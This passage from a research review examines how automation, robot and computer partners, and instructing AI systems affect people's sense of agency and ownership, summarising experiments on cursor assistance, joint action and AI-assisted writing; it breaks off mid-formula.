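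Automation can also help with an action instead of taking over a whole step. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse cursor from the centre of the screen to a target of their choice on the left or right. An algorithm pulled the cursor towards the nearest target, as if by gravity. The researchers set the strength of the pull to 0 (no assistance), 3 (mild), 6 (medium) or 9 (high). At the highest setting, once the cursor had left the starting area, it moved quickly to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

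Coyle and colleagues asked people to estimate the delay between hitting a target and hearing a beep, which came 150, 400 or 700 ms later. People underestimated the delay by 17 ms with no help and 16 ms with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and 5 ms with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was significant, although the researchers had expected the sense of agency to fall gradually as the help increased.

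People's comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help. If so, knowing that a computer is helping does not by itself reduce the sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues propose a tipping point, below which a computer can improve people's performance without reducing their sense of agency.

The evidence for that tipping point is fairly weak. The overall difference between the four levels only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and Coyle and colleagues did not ask people to rate their control. The levels are also specific to this algorithm, so "medium" help has no obvious equivalent in a car or a coding agent.

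### When help increases felt control

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded to each key press after a delay, which the experimenters lengthened to make the task harder. In the assisted condition, the computer ignored any command that would have sent the dot the wrong way. People had less actual control because a large proportion of their key presses did nothing, but they reached the square faster and reported more control over the dot than when the computer obeyed every command.

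Inoue and colleagues (2017) obtained the same result after telling people about the assistance, so the effect cannot be fully explained by people failing to notice the help and crediting themselves. In both experiments, the benefit appeared when long delays made it hard to tell what each key press had done. The help also has to improve the outcome. Ueda and colleagues cite work by Nataraj and colleagues in which people reached for objects with a virtual hand, and automation that worsened their performance also lowered their sense of agency.

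People seem to decide partly after the event how much control they had. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success or a failure. Success therefore depended on luck, and the steering was almost identical in successful and failed trials. People still reported more control over the dot when they succeeded.

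Factors other than success can also raise these ratings. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (2021) describes a virtual reality experiment in which altering what people saw of their movements raised their ratings of agency, even though their motion errors increased. The proposed explanation is that the altered image was closer to what people expected to see, which fits the comparator model.

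### How much help is too much?

If some help raises felt control and complete automation removes it, there must be a turning point in between. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for it in two experiments with 30 people each. People used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and changed width. The computer corrected a fixed share of their error at every moment:

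displayed error = (1 − a) × actual error

Here *a* is the level of automation. Suppose the joystick alone would put the cursor 100 pixels off centre. At 33% automation, the cursor appears 67 pixels off centre. At 90% it appears 10 pixels off, and at 100% it stays in the centre whatever the person does. Negative levels made people's tracking look worse, so at −33% the cursor would appear 133 pixels off. Participants were not told about these adjustments.

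After each trial, people rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The table compares their ratings with those for fully manual control.

| Level of automation | Felt control | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
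| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues put the turning point, where felt control drops below its manual level, beyond 90% automation. Felt control stopped rising earlier. The only significant increase over manual control came at 33%, and the ratings had begun to drift down before 80%. A designer who wanted to maximise felt control would therefore aim for much less than 90% automation, but could go further if the goal were only to avoid a loss.

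The percentages also refer to tracking error, not to the number of steps the machine performs, so a system that does nine tenths of a supervisor's job is not "90% automated" in this sense. People also had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. The experiment therefore shows how people feel when they are constantly active and a machine improves the results, but not how they feel when they are inactive.

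Ueda and colleagues explain the turning point by proposing that the brain weights cues by their reliability. People could not see where the cursor would have gone without help, so at 33% they had only a vague idea of the gap between their own steering and what appeared on the screen. The brain gave this cue little weight, so good performance had more influence on the sense of agency. At 95%, the gap was too large to miss, so it became a reliable cue and outweighed the good performance.

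A large tanker responds so slowly that its operator can never be sure what a given movement of the wheel has done. If Ueda and colleagues are right, the operator should therefore keep a sense of agency at even higher levels of automation than people did with the joystick. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that people may instead have worked out after the trial how much control they'd had.

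### Feeling in control of something automatic

People can also feel considerable control over something that does not respond to their actions. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), 24 people watched a black circle move across a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. The experimenters told them that on some trials the circle would stop by itself, regardless of their key press. This happened on 90 of the 105 trials in each block, with the circle stopping at a random place near the goal.

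On these automatic trials, people rated their control over stopping the circle at about 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. On the 15 manual trials, in which their key press actually stopped the circle, the average was about 7. Nakashima and Kumada did not test this difference statistically, but having actual control evidently added little to the ratings. The manual trials also tended to end further from the goal, which may have lowered their ratings.

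The set-up encouraged the illusion in two ways. First, people pressed the key on every trial, which Nakashima and Kumada required because they thought people would otherwise feel no agency at all. Second, the circle slowed down gradually, so people could not tell exactly when the braking had started.

A small visual response made the illusion slightly stronger. When the circle flashed white as people pressed the key, their average rating on automatic trials rose from 5.82 to 6.08, even though the flash was unrelated to stopping. When the circle flashed at random moments instead, the rating fell from 5.91 to 5.54, so the flash did not raise ratings simply by attracting attention. In a second experiment, a flash from a different object did not strengthen the illusion.

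Similarly, a developer might feel more in control of an AI agent's next command if the approval button lights up when they press it, although the light gives them no extra control over the command.

### Cars and swarms of small robots

Driving combines continuous steering with long periods of supervision. The usual scale for driving automation, published by SAE International, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1, the car controls either the steering or the speed. At Level 3, it does all the driving, but the person must take over when alerted.

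The 2019 review by Wen and colleagues describes a simulator experiment in which an assistance system steered only when the car strayed off the road. Drivers still reported a weaker sense of agency than in manual driving. The reviewers think this was because drivers could easily tell when the system stepped in.

Researchers who study driving rely heavily on self-reports. Measuring intentional binding requires a noticeable delay between an action and its effect, but a delay between turning the wheel and the car responding would make driving unnatural and worsen performance. Asking for ratings during a drive interrupts it, so researchers usually collect them afterwards. This gives them a single score for a period in which the sense of agency may have changed many times.

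Such changes matter most at Level 3, where control passes back and forth between the driver and the car. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses a simulator study with 33 participants to examine how these transfers affect drivers' sense of agency, how much danger and trust drivers feel, and whether they agree with the car's decision to hand over control. Their agreement matters because at Level 3 the car can determine when the driver is in charge, much as the computer's alert did in the experiment by Zanatto and colleagues.

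The newest experiments on levels of assistance use swarm interfaces, made up of many small robots that a person works with as a group. Jobert, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency*, compared nine types of assistance that differed in the system's autonomy and in how the robots were coordinated. Participants felt less agency when the system was more autonomous, and coordination also seemed to affect their sense of agency.

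Three further experiments, in *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that more assistance reduces the sense of agency. The difficulty of the task didn't change this effect. The robots' predictability affected people's sense of agency only with the least assistive techniques, perhaps because people who hand over most of the work no longer form detailed expectations about what each robot will do.

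### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between these experiments is whether people steer continuously or supervise through occasional commands. Steering gives people constant evidence that their movements matter, and moderate help leaves most of that evidence intact, while pressing "engage" gives them one piece of evidence per decision. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because drivers in the simulator steered continuously and still felt less agency when the system helped.

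It also matters who selects the action. The computer in the dot-steering experiment only blocked moves that people would not have wanted to make, whereas the autopilot chose the heading. The 2019 review describes a similar contrast in a remotely operated construction machine. When the system blended the operator's path with an ideal one, operators felt about as much agency as under manual control, and performance improved. When it assisted them towards the goal without following their path, their sense of agency fell sharply.

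A machine may be able to carry out a whole task alone without making people feel much less in control, provided that they decided in advance what it would do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to rate their sense of agency as users of household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed preserved their sense of agency even though it then acted autonomously. This finding is a problem for scales that count every additional automated step as an equal loss of control.

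The timing of robotic help may affect whether people experience the resulting action as their own. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) cites earlier studies in which robotic help improved people's performance in reaction tasks without reducing their sense of agency, particularly when the help came close to when they would have reacted anyway.

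Credit for success probably explains much of the increase in felt control in the steering experiments. With long delays, people struggled to get the dot into the square, so the computer's help turned poor results into good ones. Most drivers can keep a simulated car on the road without help, and most people can hit a large enough target with a mouse. Help adds little success in these tasks, so people may mainly notice the interference. The swarm experiments don't fit this explanation as well. If help raises felt control by preventing failure, it should reduce felt control less when the task is hard, but Jobert and colleagues found that difficulty made no difference.

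Differences in how the studies measured agency complicate all of these comparisons. The steering experiments by Wen, Ueda and their colleagues used ratings, whereas Coyle and Zanatto used judgements of time. A person asked whether a cursor was "under your control" may reasonably say yes because it went where they wanted. An interval estimate concerns the link between one action and one effect, so it may not reflect that success. This could be why help with pointing seemed to reduce agency while help with steering seemed to increase it.

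The measure can't explain the whole conflict, because ratings fell in both the autopilot experiment and the driving simulator. Researchers could separate the effect of the measure from that of the task by repeating the joystick experiment with a tone shortly after each trial's final movement, and asking people to give a rating and estimate the delay. If ratings rose and estimates became shorter at 33% automation, the increase in felt control would not come only from people taking credit for a good result. If only the ratings rose, moderate automation would have changed what people believe about their control without strengthening the perceived link between their actions and what happens.

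## Does working beside a computer or robot partner weaken the sense of agency?

A robot across the table, or a program with a name and a face, seems more like a colleague than a piece of equipment such as an autopilot or a steering aid. People may feel less in charge beside such a partner simply because it could act too, and they do report slightly less control. The effect on intentional binding is unsettled, because binding has disappeared, weakened, stayed the same or grown stronger in different experiments.

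### Acting together and acting instead

In joint action, partners coordinate to do something together, such as carrying a heavy couch across a room. Loehr (2022), in *The sense of agency in joint action*, points out that each person can have a sense of agency at two levels. They may feel both that they moved their own end of the couch and that the two of them moved it together.

Interfered agency arises when several people could act but only one needs to. For example, anyone in a crowd can call an ambulance, but each person may hold back because they assume someone else has already called. Le and colleagues take the term from Silver and colleagues (2021), who set three conditions: the other agent can act at will, the two do not act jointly, and the effects of one agent's action do not fall on the other. Laboratory tasks often relax the last condition by letting a partner's action save the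 participant from a loss.

Experiments on joint action mostly test whether people feel agency for their partner's actions, while experiments on interfered agency test whether people feel less agency for their own action because a partner might have acted first.

### Joint action with a machine

Obhi and Hall first studied pairs of people who pressed a space bar together to produce a tone. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Sense of agency in joint action* that people's estimates of the delay were the same whether they thought they or their partner had pressed first. Binding therefore seemed to extend to the partner's action.

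Obhi and Hall (2011), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, compared human and computer partners. The partner sat behind a screen and made silent key presses, and the experimenters told participants who had caused each tone. According to the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, people with a human partner showed binding whether or not they had caused the tone themselves. People with a computer partner showed none, even when they knew they had caused the tone. Because people who press keys alone at a computer normally do show binding, thinking of the computer as a partner seems to have removed it.

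Later experiments used the joint Simon task. People usually respond faster when a signal appears on the same side as the correct key, which psychologists call the Simon effect. In the joint version, each partner responds to one signal with one key, and the effect appears if people keep their partner's response in mind as well as their own. Le and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sahaï and colleagues in which people kept a human partner's actions in mind and felt some agency for them, but did neither with a computer.

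In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a machine's appearance matters by pairing 28 people with a human, a servomotor (a small motor that moves to set positions) or a full humanoid robot. With the servomotor, people's sense of agency dropped sharply for both their partner's actions and their own. It was stronger with the humanoid robot.

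A humanoid robot may help because people think of it as having intentions, or because its movements are easier to predict. *The sense of agency in human-human vs human-robot joint action* (Grynszpan, Sahaï and colleagues, 2019) suggests the second explanation. Two people moved linked handles and could feel each other's forces, but sometimes a simple program took the partner's place. According to Woolford and Suzuki, participants who had been led to expect a human believed the program was one, but they still showed weaker binding with it than with a real person.

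Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency*, tried the reverse by having a person control a humanoid robot so that it moved like a human. They told participants in one session that a person was controlling the robot, and in another that it was pre-programmed. In both sessions, participants' time estimates were about the same for the robot's actions as for their own. The researchers conclude that human movement may be enough to produce a sense of joint agency, whatever people believe about the robot. However, the estimates would also match if people felt little agency for either action.

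Beliefs seem to matter in other experiments. In earlier work by the same laboratory, *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024), people showed a stronger sense of joint agency with a robot after an initial interaction had encouraged them to see it as intentional. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues) used Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot. In the second experiment, watching Cozmo press a key produced binding in people who had played a social game with it, and weaker binding in people who had handled it as a mechanical object.

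In their first experiment, with 32 people, binding was strongest for people's own key presses, weaker for the experimenter's and weaker still for Cozmo's. Cozmo's presses still produced more binding than the control condition, in which people heard one tone and then another. As with Buehner's lever-pressing machine, people may simply have noticed that the key press caused the tone, without sharing any agency with Cozmo.

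Woolford and Suzuki matched the physical conditions more closely than most researchers have, and found no overall difference in binding between working alone, with a computer and with a person. So the loss of binding with machine partners is less reliable than the experiments by Obhi, Sahaï and Grynszpan suggest.

### Is there a "we" agency?

Binding for a partner's actions encouraged the bolder idea that people who act together may stop experiencing themselves as separate agents. Le Besnerais and colleagues distinguish two versions. In shared agency, a person feels both that "I" am doing this and that "we" are. In "we" agency, the collective experience replaces the individual one. The idea drew on anecdotes from team sports, music, dance and military drill. If it were right, it would complicate responsibility, because people rely on their sense of agency to tell their own actions from other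 people's.

Le Besnerais and colleagues argue that researchers should abandon the concept of "we" agency unless better evidence appears. Binding for both partners' actions cannot establish it, because it could equally mean "I did my part and you did yours" or "we did it". Ratings do not support it either. In one study, people made the same movements at the same time, which should blur the boundary between them. They felt that they influenced each other's movements, but they did not rate their own agency lower. In another, people who reported more control for themselves also reported more joint control, although "we" agency should produce a trade-off between the two.

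The best-known real-life example is a string quartet whose members described being absorbed in the music and following changes nobody had planned. Le Besnerais and colleagues interpret this as a complete loss of agency, with no collective agent taking over.

A simpler proposed account is that partners keep a sense of agency for themselves and also have one for each other, and that the two are linked. The main evidence for it is that replacing a human partner with a computer or robot removed binding for both the partner's actions and the participant's own. This evidence is the weakest part of the argument, because in the experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues, binding with the program was weaker than with a person but still stronger than in a condition without any action. The later null result from Woolford and Suzuki fits the account even less well.

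A newer study, *Self-other distinction modulates the sense of self-agency during joint actions* (Zapparoli, Mariano and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker sense of agency in joint actions than in solo ones. Binding recovered when the task made each person's contribution more obvious. Since clearer roles can undo the loss, it probably comes from uncertainty about who did what and need not mean that two selves have merged.

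### The robot and the balloon

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested interfered agency with a game in which it was always clear who had acted. They adapted the game from one that Beyer and colleagues had used with human partners in 2017.

Thirty people sat opposite a Cozmo robot with a screen lying flat between them. A balloon on the screen inflated towards a pin, and the person could stop it by tapping a cube. Stopping always cost points, but it cost fewer the longer the person waited:

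| When the person stopped the balloon | Points lost |
|---|---|
| At up to 17% of its maximum size | 46–60 |
| Between 17% and 33% | 31–45 |
| Between 33% and 50% | 16–29 |
| Above 50% | 1–15 |
| Never, so the balloon burst | 80–100 |

The balloon's inflation speed varied, so waiting was risky. In half the blocks, Cozmo moved away from its cube and went to sleep, leaving the person to play alone. In the other half, it woke up and could also stop the balloon. The person lost nothing if Cozmo acted, but both lost points if neither did. The experimenters programmed Cozmo to act on 60% of these joint trials, and only if the person had not acted by the time the inflation was 90% complete.

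A coloured dot showed who had stopped the balloon. People then saw how many points they had lost and rated their control over that outcome from 1 to 8. On trials where they had stopped the balloon themselves, their ratings averaged 6.50 when they played alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted. People felt more in control when they lost fewer points, but this cannot explain the drop, since they lost slightly fewer points on the joint trials.

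Ciardo and colleagues argue that the drop occurs because people have to consider what Cozmo might do, which makes it harder to decide when to tap. The hidden-arrow experiments had already suggested that people feel less control when an action is harder to choose.

A simpler explanation is that people felt less control because something else could have changed the outcome. To test this, Ciardo and colleagues replaced the robot with air pumps and recruited 30 new participants. A new pump always inflated the balloon until it burst or the person stopped it. An old, faulty pump followed the same schedule as Cozmo and sometimes broke down, which saved the person from losing any points. Ratings averaged 5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

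In a third experiment, with 26 people in the analysis, participants played with Cozmo on one day and with a human on another. They could see only the human's hand, and the experimenters told this partner through headphones when to act. Ratings fell from 6.58 when participants played alone to 6.28 with a partner, and the drop did not differ significantly between the human and the robot.

Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the drop depends on seeing the partner as an agent with intentions. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the pump and the robot appeared in separate experiments and the researchers did not test whether the 0.27-point drop with Cozmo was larger than the 0.10-point drop with the faulty pump. People in the pump experiment also stopped the balloon earlier and gave lower ratings throughout, perhaps because a faulty pump made the set-up seem unreliable.

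The old pump also differed from Cozmo in that it stopped the balloon by failing, whereas Cozmo stopped it by doing something. A timer that visibly pressed a button would have separated the effect of acting from that of seeming to have a mind, because it would have acted without seeming to have one. People's ratings of how humanlike, lively and intelligent Cozmo seemed were not significantly related to their ratings of control.

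### When ratings fall and binding grows

Le and colleagues moved the game online and measured both ratings and binding. The instructions introduced a smiling emoji, "Bobby", as a virtual partner. A white circle grew on the screen, and people pressed the space bar to stop it before it turned red. As in the balloon game, they lost fewer points the longer they waited but lost the most if nobody acted. When Bobby was playing, the program let it act on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

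Pressing the space bar produced a tone, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 ms later. A different tone and a blue circle meant that Bobby had acted. People then held down the space bar for as long as they thought had passed between the tone and the colour change. Le and colleagues divided the length of this press by the true delay, so a lower ratio means stronger binding. Finally, people rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

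The first experiment had 142 participants, and the analysis included 123. In a baseline condition, participants watched the circle stop by itself, with neither avatar on the screen. The second experiment had 110 participants, and the analysis included 102. This experiment used longer delays, from 750 to 1,250 ms, and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| Average for trials on which the person acted | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
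|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control, first experiment | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Rated control, second experiment | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced ÷ true delay, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Reproduced ÷ true delay, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Ratings of control fell in both experiments when the partner, Bobby, could act, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first and 0.58 in the second. People still felt far more control than in the baseline condition, where the average rating was 32.1. The drop depended on Bobby's ability to act. Ratings were clearly lower when Bobby could act than when it only watched, and they did not differ significantly between working while Bobby watched and working alone.

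Binding went the other way, with people reproducing delays as shorter when Bobby could act than when they were alone. In the first experiment, the ratio of reproduced to actual delay was 0.91 with Bobby and 0.98 alone, so people would reproduce an 800 ms delay as about 728 ms with Bobby and 784 ms alone. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Bayes factor was only 2.31 in the first experiment and reached the conventional threshold of 3 only when Le and colleagues combined the evidence from both.

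Le and colleagues also conclude that binding grew only because Bobby could act, but their data support this explanation only for the ratings. Binding when Bobby watched fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

### Testing the explanation

Like Ciardo and colleagues, Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings by suggesting that wondering whether a partner will act makes one's own decision harder. But the ratings could also be lower because people lost more points. Bobby sometimes stopped the circle while people were waiting to stop it later and lose fewer points. Those trials were excluded from the analysis, so the remaining trials probably included a larger share of early stops, which lost more points. Ciardo and colleagues found that people feel less control when they lose more points, and they took the losses into account. Le and colleagues checked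 whether the results depended on how often people acted, which was 82% of trials alone and 68% with Bobby in the first experiment. They found no relationship, but this check does not show whether people lost more points per stop.

Le and colleagues propose that binding was stronger with Bobby because people had more choice. Alone, they had to act to avoid the worst outcome, but with Bobby they could also leave it to their partner. *Feeling in control when things go well*, a meta-analysis by Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025), gives this some support because it found stronger binding for freely chosen actions. It also found stronger binding for good outcomes than for bad ones in most contexts, so bigger losses with Bobby would not explain the increase in binding.

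But choice alone does not explain why the ratings fell. In the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that Toida cites, having a choice changed people's ratings but not their binding. Le and colleagues therefore need two processes, one in which choice strengthens binding and another in which thinking about the partner lowers ratings. They also suggest that the brain strengthens the link between an action and its effect to keep a person's own actions distinct from a partner's. This is plausible, but they did not predict the direction of the binding effect before the experiments, and it is hard to see why the same process would not have protected binding in Obhi and Hall's experiment with a computer.

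Mental workload is another possible cause. Thinking about Bobby takes effort, which could draw attention away from time and make intervals seem shorter. Le and colleagues counter that earlier work found weaker binding under higher workload. That makes the explanation less likely, but the experiments cannot rule it out because the baseline condition never included Bobby. If people also gave shorter estimates when they merely watched the circle stop while Bobby was playing, the change would not depend on their own action.

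An experiment with Ciardo's faulty pump could test the choice explanation. The pump gives people the same option of waiting but no partner to think about. If binding grows with the pump too, choice is probably responsible. If it grows only with Bobby, the partner must matter in some other way.

Seeing Bobby as humanlike did not seem to matter. Le and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to attribute human qualities to machines, animals and other things, and found no relationship between this tendency and either ratings or binding.

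### How firm is the pattern?

The drop in ratings is the better-established result. It appeared in two experiments with Cozmo and two with Bobby, and Beyer and colleagues had already found it with partners people believed were human. The drop is modest, and most of these studies used closely related versions of one game.

In *The sense of agency in joint actions*, Zapparoli, Paulesu and colleagues (2022) combined a meta-analysis of indirect measures, such as binding, with a systematic review of people's ratings. They conclude that people can feel agency for a partner's actions, depending strongly on how well they can predict the partner's movements and the effects of those movements. Contextual cues mainly affected explicit judgements and did not change the feeling of agency as measured indirectly.

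This agrees with the fall in Le and colleagues' ratings but not with the rise in binding, because telling people that Bobby could act changed the context but not the movement. The meta-analysis covers joint action, whereas Bobby's game involves interfered agency, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, two experiments with borderline Bayesian evidence are weak evidence for an exception.

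Prediction also helps explain some of the conflicting results with machines. People may have found it hard to relate the servomotor's movements to their own, but easy to relate those of a robot under human control. In Woolford and Suzuki's task, the computer pulled the participant's hand along, so people could feel each press coming even when they had not chosen it. But prediction does not explain why people in Obhi and Hall's experiment lost binding for key presses they made themselves.

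### Scripted partners and AI agents

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that research on how people act together can guide the design of AI systems. The partners in these experiments were much simpler than an AI agent. Cozmo and Bobby each did one thing at a set point on a fixed share of trials. They had no plan, could not take instructions or explain themselves, and did not adapt to the person. They also did the same job as the participant, whereas a coding agent writes and runs commands and the developer decides whether to allow them.

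The joint-action results are probably the least applicable to coding agents. They seem to depend on predicting a partner's movements, and a coding agent makes no movements that a person could see or feel. A developer may predict what the agent will write next, but none of these experiments tested whether that kind of prediction has the same effect.

Interfered agency has a closer counterpart in practice, when a developer and an automated check both review a coding agent's actions and either can stop a dangerous command. Suppose the developer blocks a command that would delete a table. Judging by the experiments with Cozmo and Bobby, the developer would feel slightly less control over this outcome than without the check. If the check seems more like the faulty pump, a mechanism that may or may not work, the difference could be smaller or absent.

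Participants in these games also learned almost immediately who had acted, whereas a developer who leaves a command alone may never learn whether the check examined it.

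## Do people feel that what an AI did on their instruction was their own doing?

Cozmo and Bobby acted on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the participant wanted. An AI agent acts because someone asked it to, so that person has more reason to see the result as their own doing. A developer whose agent cleans up a database might think "I did that", as a manager might after giving the job to an employee.

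People who oversee AI agents probably keep some, but not all, of the feeling that what the agent does is their own doing. People who write or program with AI help feel less ownership of the work than people who work without it, but they often still claim many of the ideas as their own. People also tend to say that they caused what a computer did if their instruction determined the result. But this evidence comes from simple tasks and questionnaires, and none of these studies measured professionals' sense of agency while they oversaw an agent.

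### Orders to other people

Psychologists first studied this question with people giving commands to other people. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) paired people as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 100 to 600 ms later. The follower responded to the tone by pressing another key as quickly as possible. One of the two then estimated the length of one interval in this sequence.

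In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's key press and the tone. They also gave shorter estimates for the gap between the tone and the follower's key press, so they seemed to bind the follower's action to their own as if they had caused it. The second experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, added another tone after the follower's key press. Both results held, but leaders and followers gave similar estimates for the gap before the final tone.

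Pfister and colleagues concluded that neither partner showed binding for the final tone, but were unsure why. Leaders may have discounted the tone because they knew the follower had caused it. The tone may also have come too long after the leader's key press, or after too many other events. An AI agent that takes ten actions per instruction puts even more events between the instruction and the result.

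In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied orders that had real consequences. Women worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed either way. One of the keys also gave the victim a painful electric shock, and each shock earned money. In one condition the executor chose the key while the commander watched, and in the other the commander told the executor which key to press.

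The commander and the executor both estimated the delay between the executor's key press and the tone. These are the averages for the 35 people in the analysis:

| Who chose the key | Executor's estimate | Commander's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | 437 ms | 475 ms |
| Commander | 487 ms | 477 ms |

Taking orders weakened binding in executors, but giving orders did not strengthen it in commanders. The Bayes factor for commanders was 0.23, which is substantial evidence against an effect as large as the researchers expected. Even so, commanders who gave orders rated their responsibility at 81.5% on average, not significantly below the 89% for executors who chose freely.

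The commanders had given their orders aloud and then judged the timing of another person's key press, which could explain the lack of binding. In a second experiment, with 31 people in the analysis, the commanders therefore sent each order by pressing a key and estimated the delay between that press and the tone. These estimates did not differ significantly between three conditions, but ratings of responsibility did, averaging 90% when the executor had to obey, 64% when a computer scrambled the orders at random and 42% when the executor could refuse.

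Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported the responsibility they thought they *should* feel. A simpler explanation is that commanders understood how far their orders determined the result and answered accordingly. Either way, the ratings are better evidence of what people believed than of what giving the order felt like.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had people order either a human or a simple robot to press a button. In the 28 people whose estimates were usable, binding did not depend on who or what carried out the order. But in the full group of 48, people felt more responsible when they commanded the robot (86%) than when they commanded the human (76%). This fits the researchers' expectation that people can share responsibility more easily with another person than with a machine. An AI agent that makes its own choices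 may fall between the human and the robot.

### Instructions to a computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced Pfister's follower with a computer. In their first online experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. To give a specific instruction, people pressed an arrow key, and the voice repeated its direction. To give a general one, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random.

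The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. The researchers also removed the beep, so the computer's voice responded directly to the key press. The table shows how long people judged each gap to be, adjusted for its true length.

| Gap | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Shorter (p < .001) | – |
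| Beep or key press to computer's voice | No significant difference (p = .333) | 42 ms shorter (p = .006) |
| Computer's voice to movement | Longer (p = .005) | 31 ms longer, not significant (p = .059) |

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. Only the second experiment supports the claim about the first response, because the voice showed no binding when a beep came before it.

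The second half relies partly on a non-significant result (p = .059). If the true average were zero, an average at least this far from zero would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. This does not show that the true average is zero. The reported mean and standard deviation give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 62 ms. Almost all of this range is on the side of longer estimates, so the result is evidence against strong binding for the movement, at least on the researchers' scale.

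However, zero on that scale means that people's error matched the one expected for that length of gap, not that they judged the gap accurately. People's errors depended on how long the gap was, so the researchers calculated the expected error for each length and analysed how far people departed from it. Those departures average about zero across all the gaps, so if people judge one gap to be shorter than expected, they must judge another to be longer. The second experiment had only two gaps, so the −42 ms and the +31 ms are largely the same finding.

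The experiment establishes a difference of about 73 ms between the two gaps. People may have shown no binding for the movement, or some binding but less than for the voice. The gaps also differed in other ways, because the first ran from a key press to a spoken word and the second from a spoken word to something on the screen. A condition in which the computer spoke and moved the ghost without instruction would have shown how people judge the second gap when they have done nothing.

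The ratings were clearer. When asked how far they had caused the ghost to move, people mostly said that they had when they chose the direction and that they had not when the computer chose, even if its random choice won them points.

The experiment did not test whether people feel that a bad outcome was their own doing when it came from a specific instruction they gave. When participants could choose, they picked the winning direction over 99% of the time, and the researchers excluded the few exceptions. The experiment therefore has no case like that of a developer whose agent deletes a table the company needs.

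The computer also followed a simple script that repeated the person's choice or picked at random, so it could not misunderstand an instruction or work out a plan. A vague request to an AI agent differs from pressing the space bar because the agent tries to work out what the person wants. The results apply best when the person has already decided everything that matters, like the users in the study by Yang and colleagues who had programmed their own household robots.

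Generative AI often adds things that nobody asked for. *Who did it?* (Didion, Wolski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a tool that redraws an image when the user drags part of it. Sometimes the tool only moved the face as directed, and sometimes it also changed what the picture showed, for example by turning a lion into a fox. People judged that they had more agency when the image was closer to what they might expect. But binding was strongest for abstract images, which showed nothing recognisable. There is no obvious reason why people would feel most like the author of those, so binding probably reflected something else about the images.

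### Ownership of AI-assisted work

Most research on generative AI is about psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. This is different from having caused the work to exist. A person who types "write a wedding speech" caused the speech but may not feel that it is theirs.

According to the theory of psychological ownership, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, putting themselves into it and getting to know it. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, tested whether AI help interferes with this by having 138 people complete a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. People who used the assistant reported less control over the text, less investment in it and less knowledge of it, and they felt it was a poorer match for who they were. These reductions lowered their sense of ownership.

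People who used the assistant also felt less responsible for the text, and Rose and colleagues found that ownership "fully mediates" this effect. Mediation analysis splits an effect into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

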